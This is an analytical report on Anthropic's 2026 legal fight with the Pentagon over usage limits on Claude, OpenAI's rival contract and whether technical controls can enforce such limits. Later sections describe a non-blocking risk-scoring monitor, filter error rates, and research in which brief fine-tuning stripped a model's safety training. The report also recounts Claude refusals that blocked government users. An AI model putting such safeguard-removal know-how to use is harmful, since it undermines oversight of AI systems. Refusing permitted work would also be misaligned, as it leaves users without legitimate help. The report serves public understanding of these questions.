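The Pentagon at first accepted limits on how it could use Claude. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

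That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

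On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. One heading in the memorandum read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei made his case publicly in a long essay that month and in a *New York Times* interview in February.

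The two men met on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers and none would ever hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence systems on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

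One threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, while the other implied that the military needed it. Both could be true, because a state can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But Hegseth was willing to drop both threats if Anthropic signed, and a signed contract would not stop a supplier that intended sabotage. This suggests he meant the threats mainly as pressure.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic, that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that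 the decision was "final."

The Pentagon had not yet written the risk assessment that was supposed to justify the decision. Michael finished a four-page assessment on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. By then, OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that someone might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first decide in writing that less intrusive measures won't be enough, and must explain this to Congress. A company can challenge the decision in an ordinary federal trial court.

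The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and covers agencies across the government. It refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. An agency must normally notify the supplier and let it reply before acting, but can do both afterwards if national security requires urgent action. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review the decision.

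Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the first designation and both social media orders in San Francisco, and the second designation in Washington.

| Measure | What it did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Ended all federal agencies' use of Claude | Lin blocked it on 26 March, and permanently on 27 August |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | The same |
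| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | The same |
| Designation under section 4713, 3 March | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit left it in force on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September |

Lin's order of 26 March was a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before the final decision if the plaintiff will probably win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. She thought Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for its speech. Her order restored the situation that existed before Trump's post, but the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to another supplier by ordinary means. The government appealed, but it complied with the order and never asked for an emergency suspension.

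Two weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. Their ruling was four pages long, compared with 43 for Lin's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the result "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

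The harm to Anthropic may have looked limited partly because Lin had already blocked the wider bans. MeriTalk reported that after the April ruling, Anthropic could still work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon. Defence contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and scheduled the argument for 19 May.

### What Judge Lin found in the record

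On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. To prove retaliation, a company must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can then defeat the claim only by showing that it *would* have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

Lin found the first part easy because officials had put their reasons in writing. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his risk assessment, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had made it more dangerous.

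On the second part, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without any security concern, and had mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute reached the newspapers.

The timing fits punishment for refusing the contract term as well as punishment for speaking out. On 24 February Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term, not to anything Amodei had said in public. The punishment came on the day of the deadline, which was also the day after Amodei's statement.

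The government's own lawyers weakened the first of these explanations. They wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. If the danger would have existed even with a signed contract, the refusal can hardly have created it.

Evidence before the court also contradicted the main security claim. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but in another declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government never rebutted that evidence. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

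Other documents made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei what appears to be a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

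Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. The identical letters he sent to six congressional committees did not mention any less intrusive measure he had considered. The rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

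Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process, because nothing was urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic could reply. Hegseth's order also kept Claude in military use for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

By the end, the government had stopped defending Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it. At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

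Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies on some claims because they had either taken no part or taken only interim steps, and she agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these limits had more than once blocked government users' requests. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters'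 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To make an example of a public critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because the law covers covert sabotage and not open disagreement | Yes, because Claude's limits might stop it from working |
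| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One refers to "an adversary", which is hard to apply to an American supplier with a top secret clearance, while the other refers to "any person", which easily includes one. A limit that a company trains into its model might also count as a way to "otherwise manipulate" a product. But that phrase ends a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, so one can reasonably take the whole list to be about bad intentions.

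Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had raised this point at the oral argument in May. Discussing the same words, she said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of malice, Law & Crime reported.

The judges also drew different conclusions from what appear to be the same incidents. Lin found that one set of refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

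A commander could still reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses legitimate requests. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but weak evidence that the company might sabotage this one.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting the contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The First Amendment protects a company that criticises the government, but in the majority's view it did not protect Anthropic from the consequences of refusing a term. By this reasoning, a government could penalise a company for keeping its pledge, as long as officials said nothing about the company's opinions. The majority found no retaliation even though Hegseth and Trump had said a great deal about Anthropic's opinions.

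The CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors unsure what might count as one.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complained that Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about urgency, which the majority excused as harmless error. In August the same court had ruled that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Anthropic said it had received less protection than alleged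 foreign terrorist organisations do.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear this one would not by itself lift the designation.

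### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. The only brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress can forbid a use of AI.

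The institute also argued that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it means no harm. If every supplier set its own conditions, officers would have to check each one's rules before acting. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits, which a commander under attack could hardly do.

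The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would add conditions later. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This reverses the roles in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the military can't easily leave once it has built its systems around Claude. A buyer that expects this has good reason to insist on unrestricted use from the start, or to go elsewhere.

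Anthropic could accept most of this argument. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it replace Claude. A company that declines to sell its product for some purpose doesn't control what the military does, so long as the military can buy from someone else, as Hegseth himself had said it could.

The government's right to choose its own suppliers also cannot justify everything it did to Anthropic. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth tried to stop private companies from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

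The section 4713 designation is easier to defend because it concerns only the Pentagon's own systems. Government lawyers said ending the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach those systems through other contractors. That is a real problem, but Michael did not mention it in his assessment. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors.

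At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao emphasised that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the models the Pentagon bought instead are also unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other models in this respect. Unpredictability might justify more testing of every model, but it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic's.

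The argument for deferring to elected officials also supports Anthropic on one point. Congress set the conditions under which a defense secretary may label a supplier a security risk, and it required the secretary to explain the decision to its committees. The secretary weakened democratic control over the military when he skipped that explanation.

### How much did the courts protect Anthropic?

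The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue when the dispute began. Anthropic estimated that all the government's measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the value of the whole agreement. In terms of the earlier rule for when a company holds firm, the business Anthropic lost by refusing (K) was therefore small, and the harm from retaliation (P) was very large. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but how much it would lose by keeping its pledge depended heavily on the courts.

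Some of the damage to Anthropic came before any court could act. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about how dealing with it might affect them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

Lin blocked the broadest measures after 27 days, and the government obeyed her for months. This is good evidence that US courts can still restrain a president in a dispute he cares about. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is weaker evidence that courts are failing, since judges have long deferred to the government on national security and one of the three judges on the panel dissented.

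Anthropic has nevertheless been shut out of Pentagon work since March. On 3 June, the Pentagon formally refused to reconsider its supply chain risk determination, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination*. By then it had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, and a later victory for Anthropic would not undo those agreements. Lin's injunction also did not restrict the government's other powers, including the export controls the government used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

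The lawsuits did more to expose the government's reasons than to lift the penalty. Anthropic said it did not receive the section 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Without the two cases, the public would probably never have seen Michael's friendly email of 4 March or learned that his assessment came after Hegseth's announcement.

A smaller company might not have held out. If it sold mostly to the military, it would have lost nearly all its business to the one designation that survived, and Lin's ruling would have saved very little. It would also have needed lawyers willing to fight the administration in two courts at once. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) came from WilmerHale, which had sued a year earlier over Trump's order against the firm.

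## What is a contract limit worth when the government can change the law?

The day after OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon, it published parts of the contract and claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But most of the clauses it quotes are narrower than this list, because they forbid only what American law or Pentagon policy already forbids.

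### What the February clauses allow

The first clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". Nothing in the published text gives OpenAI a say in what is lawful. Pentagon lawyers decide first, and a court might review their decision months or years later. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) sees this as the main difference from the terms Anthropic wanted. Anthropic tried to name the forbidden uses and keep the power to enforce the ban, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws that the government interprets. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

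Under the weapons clause, the models will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not human control, so this ban may cover very few weapons. The ban also refers to Pentagon policy without a date, and the defense secretary can rewrite that policy. The contract does cite the directive's January 2023 version by date, but only for its testing requirements. If the Pentagon drops some of those tests, OpenAI could argue that the old ones still apply to its models.

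For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to obey the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and existing intelligence law. That law includes FISA, a 1978 statute on foreign intelligence surveillance, and Executive Order 12333, which a president can rewrite alone. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* points out that monitoring with almost any constraint would no longer be "unconstrained".

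Agencies may also argue that data they have bought is not "private". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data in bulk and didn't think it needed a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that using AI to analyse purchased data could amount to mass surveillance, which current law does not prohibit.

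The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic reportedly ended over a final dispute about commercial data. According to New York Times reporting that Transformer cites, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

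OpenAI's first replies to critics were weak. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency's own account contradicts this. Mulligan later acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying data, but said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. When Transformer asked where the contract said this, she did not answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

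### Did the March amendment close the gap?

On 2 March OpenAI announced two new sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its models.

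The second sentence is a significant improvement because it appears to forbid something the law allows. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, agreed that it would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But in comments reprinted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), he also described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer could get around it. FISA uses "surveillance" to mean intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that searching purchased records doesn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single request for the names of people who visited a particular mosque might be neither.

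The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. Agencies that spy on foreigners also collect many Americans' messages and call this "incidental" collection. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that in 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Within months, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it routinely collected vast amounts of such data. Tillipman argues that the ban may mean little unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products of other work.

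It is also puzzling that the Pentagon accepted this clause three days after refusing Anthropic's limit on commercial data. Its officials may have changed their minds after the public backlash, or they may read the clause more loosely than OpenAI does. Anthropic may also have asked for more. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, claimed that Anthropic had wanted to stop the military from using any public database.

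The two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* reported on it in early March. No signed copy is public. Biddle obtained an amended contract dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI told him in September that its signed agreement reflected its red lines, but it listed the three red lines from February and did not mention the March wording.

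Warren asked the Pentagon in July whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether the eight companies' contracts allowed incidental surveillance. Neither side had published the full text by September, so outsiders can't answer either question. The March amendment is probably in force, because inventing one would risk another revolt by OpenAI's staff and customers. But its exact wording matters a great deal, and the only public evidence of that wording is OpenAI's announcement.

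### Does the contract freeze today's law?

OpenAI says that a change in the law would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". That phrase appears in OpenAI's explanation but not in the clauses it published. Mulligan said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful when the contract was signed. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, whose anonymous authors consulted an expert in national security law, calls this a highly unusual interpretation. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when someone uses the model. The one dated reference, to Directive 3000.09, suggests that the drafters knew how to specify a version and did so only once, which also counts against OpenAI. An unpublished clause could still prove OpenAI right.

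The table shows who decides what each published term means, assuming that no hidden clause freezes the law.

| Term | Who interprets it first? | What could loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Pentagon lawyers | A new law, executive order or legal opinion |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where policy requires human control | The Pentagon | A new Pentagon policy |
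| Testing under the 2023 directive | The Pentagon | A looser reading of the old text |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" | The Pentagon | A new law or executive order |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | The Pentagon, though OpenAI can object | A narrow reading of "surveillance" or "intentionally" |
| No use by the NSA and similar agencies | Both sides | A new agreement |

OpenAI says it could end the contract over a breach of any of these terms. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations), Duffy argues that only this freedom to leave enforces the agreement. Anthropic had assumed that it too could leave. OpenAI replies that it doesn't rely on the contract alone, since it runs its models in the cloud behind its own filters. But the contract allows all lawful uses, and Tillipman asks whether the contract or the filter would prevail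 if a filter blocked a lawful use.

### What the government owes when it changes the rules

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) is the leading case on government promises that a later law overrides. In the 1980s many American savings banks failed, and the federal insurer could not afford to pay all their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count "goodwill", an accounting entry that covered the gap between a failed bank's debts and its assets, towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this practice. Regulators then seized two of the three banks in the case because they had too little capital under the new rules.

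The government relied on two doctrines in its defence. Under the *unmistakability doctrine*, a contract limits the government's power to make law only if its terms do so unmistakably. Under the *sovereign acts doctrine*, the government does not have to pay when a general law, passed for public reasons, prevents it from keeping a contract. Without such rules, any supplier might be able to charge the public for a change in policy.

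The banks won by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter reasoned that making the government pay damages would not stop Congress from changing the law, so the contracts didn't need unmistakable terms. He also rejected the sovereign acts defence, partly because much of the new law's effect was to release the government from its own promises. But Souter spoke for only four of the nine justices, and for fewer on some points. Justice Antonin Scalia and two others reached the same result mainly through ordinary contract interpretation, as the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* explains. This split makes it harder to predict how courts would apply the decision to a very different contract.

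*Winstar* would help OpenAI most if Congress passed a law cancelling the limits that suppliers put on military AI. OpenAI could then claim damages for a promise the government was no longer allowed to keep, though the government would argue that the law was a general one. But a new law is more likely to permit extra surveillance than to require it. The Pentagon could then still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's models for that surveillance, so neither doctrine would give it much of an excuse. If it had promised only to obey the law, however, that surveillance would not break the promise, and OpenAI would have no claim.

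Even a clearly worded limit lasts only as long as the government wants to keep the supplier. Under ordinary procurement contracts, the government can *terminate for convenience*, which means it can end the contract whenever that serves its interests. It developed this power so that it could stop buying weapons when a war ended. It pays for work already done and the costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected to earn later. The Pentagon could therefore lawfully replace OpenAI with a supplier that imposed no limits.

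A company that wins a contract claim against the United States also generally gets money, not an order requiring the government to perform. Most large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can rarely order an agency to stop doing something. Tillipman notes that under an ordinary contract, the supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI's 2025 deal was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside many of these rules. OpenAI's rights to end the contract or challenge a breach may therefore be stronger or weaker than usual, depending on what it negotiated.

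### Following one breach to the end

Suppose that, while the March wording is in force, a Pentagon office buys phone location records for two million Americans and uses an OpenAI model to list everyone who attended a series of protests. OpenAI's engineers notice the search and the company complains, but the Pentagon replies that a single search of lawfully purchased records is not surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

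OpenAI could end the contract, but if it is wrong about what the terms mean, it would itself be in breach and might owe the Pentagon the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose leaving means giving up $20 million in profit, the replacement would cost an extra $60 million, and OpenAI has a 50% chance of winning in court. Leaving would then cost OpenAI $50 million on average (20 + 0.5 × 60), before any retaliation. If clearer wording raised its chance of winning to 90%, the average cost would fall to $26 million. Vague terms therefore make OpenAI less likely to use the one remedy it has mentioned.

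If OpenAI stays and sues, it will probably get very little. Contract damages are meant to put a company in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its word. The Pentagon paid for this search like any other, so OpenAI has lost no money on the contract. It might lose customers once they hear about the search, but courts usually treat such losses as too indirect or uncertain to compensate. The penalty S in the earlier rule for when a government keeps its promise is therefore close to zero, even if judges are independent and officials obey them.

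The savings banks at least could show large financial losses. Even so, Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in *Winstar*, waited fifteen years after Congress changed the law before an appeals court upheld its award of about $381 million in 2004.

The two sides could agree in advance on a payment for each breach. Courts will enforce such a term if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the supplier's loss, but not if it is a punishment. It would be hard to show that the amount is a reasonable estimate here, because most of the harm falls on the people whose records the Pentagon searched.

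One of those people, a woman who attended a protest, is not a party to the contract. To sue under it, she would have to show that OpenAI and the Pentagon meant to give her rights she could enforce, and courts rarely accept this for government contracts. She would probably have to rely on the Constitution or a statute instead. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency has said the ruling does not cover data it buys.

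She would also have to show that the Pentagon had searched her records. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret. If she won despite these obstacles, a judge could order the Pentagon to stop the searches and perhaps delete the results, which is more than OpenAI could expect from its contract claim. She would be much less likely to receive any money.

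### Should these limits be in contracts or in law?

A promise to stay within the law, like Trump's June pledge on surveillance, loosens whenever the law does or government lawyers reinterpret it. A promise not to search purchased location data about Americans stays the same until the parties change the contract. But even a limit on a specific act can contain an escape clause. According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered in its talks with Anthropic to keep human oversight of the AI and the ability to override it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let officials decide that no oversight was appropriate.

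The government could also keep such limits out of new contracts without changing any law. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a similar rule. According to Tillipman, its draft would bar a model from using its supplier's policies as grounds for refusing to produce data or analysis.

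Tillipman and Duffy argue that Congress, not suppliers, should set the limits on military AI and surveillance. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, while a statute could cover every supplier and any model the Pentagon builds itself. The public can read a statute and vote against the people who passed it. Congress could also give people under surveillance the right to sue for a fixed sum. At $1,000 per person, searching two million people's records would cost the government $2 billion instead of almost nothing.

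But a statute also depends on the people who interpret it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret intelligence court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly everyone in the United States. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress voted to end it the following month. Public law did eventually stop the programme, but only after the leak, and nine years after the secret court first accepted it.

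The phone companies had known about the orders all along, yet none challenged them in court before the leak. Companies may therefore do a poor job of protecting other people's privacy even when they know what the government is doing. An AI company can in principle stop supplying its model without waiting for a judge, but the government may force it to continue. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

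## Can technical controls or outside monitors do the work of courts?

The government might not have needed its legal powers to keep using Claude, because Anthropic had no way to switch it off. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with the model.

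The commercial version of Claude has more protections than Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful requests as they arrive and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's live safeguards were limited to a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out from a journalist, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200.

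Some early accounts gave Anthropic more control than the court found it had. Emil Michael assumed in his risk assessment that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Tillipman wrote that Anthropic had tried to keep the power to enforce its bans, but in practice it could only complain, sue or stop supplying new models. OpenAI was closer to the court's finding when it wrote in February that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, although it was defending its own deal at the time.

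### Ways to build in a refusal

A *technical control* is a limit that a company builds into a model or the way it delivers the model. The table compares three such controls with a contract alone and with publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

| Arrangement | Can the company see a breach? | Can it stop one? | How could a government remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms only | No | Only by suing or ending the contract, and an installed copy may keep running | Demand new terms |
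| Training the model to refuse | No | Yes, where the training works | Retrain the model if it has the weights, or demand a new version |
| Filters on the company's servers | Often | Yes, by blocking requests or cutting off service | Order or press the company to change them |
| Company staff in the loop | If officials show them the work | They can object and alert the company | Withdraw their security clearances |
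| Published weights | No | No | Retrain its own copy |

OpenAI says its Pentagon deal combines several of these controls. According to the company, it provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working with the government, and won't supply models without safety training. If this is accurate, OpenAI has far more control than Anthropic had, but nobody outside has confirmed how the system works on a classified network.

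OpenAI argues that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon that attacks without further human approval. Hosting is even less of an obstacle to surveillance, since data centres routinely search millions of records. When OpenAI explains why its models won't be used for mass surveillance, it cites its filters, the contract and existing law, but not cloud hosting.

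The filters have to classify a request mostly from its text. A request to match phone locations with a list of addresses can look the same whether the phones belong to foreign spies or to churchgoers in Ohio. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 real breaches and about 1,000 harmless requests. If the filter blocks every request it flags, about 1,000 legitimate requests will fail each day. If staff with security clearances check the flagged requests first, they will have to read nearly 1,100 a day.

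Those staff also depend on the government for their clearances. An engineer who found a breach could tell cleared colleagues, a government watchdog or a committee of Congress, but she could face prosecution if she told a newspaper. A company can also give up its filters by agreement. Google reportedly agreed to change its filters at the government's request.

Training a model to refuse works even where the company cannot monitor its use. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than twenty cents' worth of further training. Developers have since improved their defences. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from a model's training data, which made the missing knowledge much harder to restore. Removing training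 data wouldn't work for surveillance, because surveillance requires the ability to read and compare records, which almost every office customer also wants.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control the copies. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little more. Days later, it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

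### Does the power to refuse make a supplier a security risk?

A company's pledge is easier to believe if the company can stop a forbidden use. But the more easily a supplier can disable its product, the more reason a military has to worry about depending on it. In September the D.C. Circuit accepted that worry as a lawful ground for excluding Claude from Pentagon systems.

CCIA explains that the majority defined the statute's words very broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control a product, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow the product's function. A supplier's motive made no difference. On this reading, a filter that blocks a request could count as a supply chain risk even if the company installed it openly and for good reasons.

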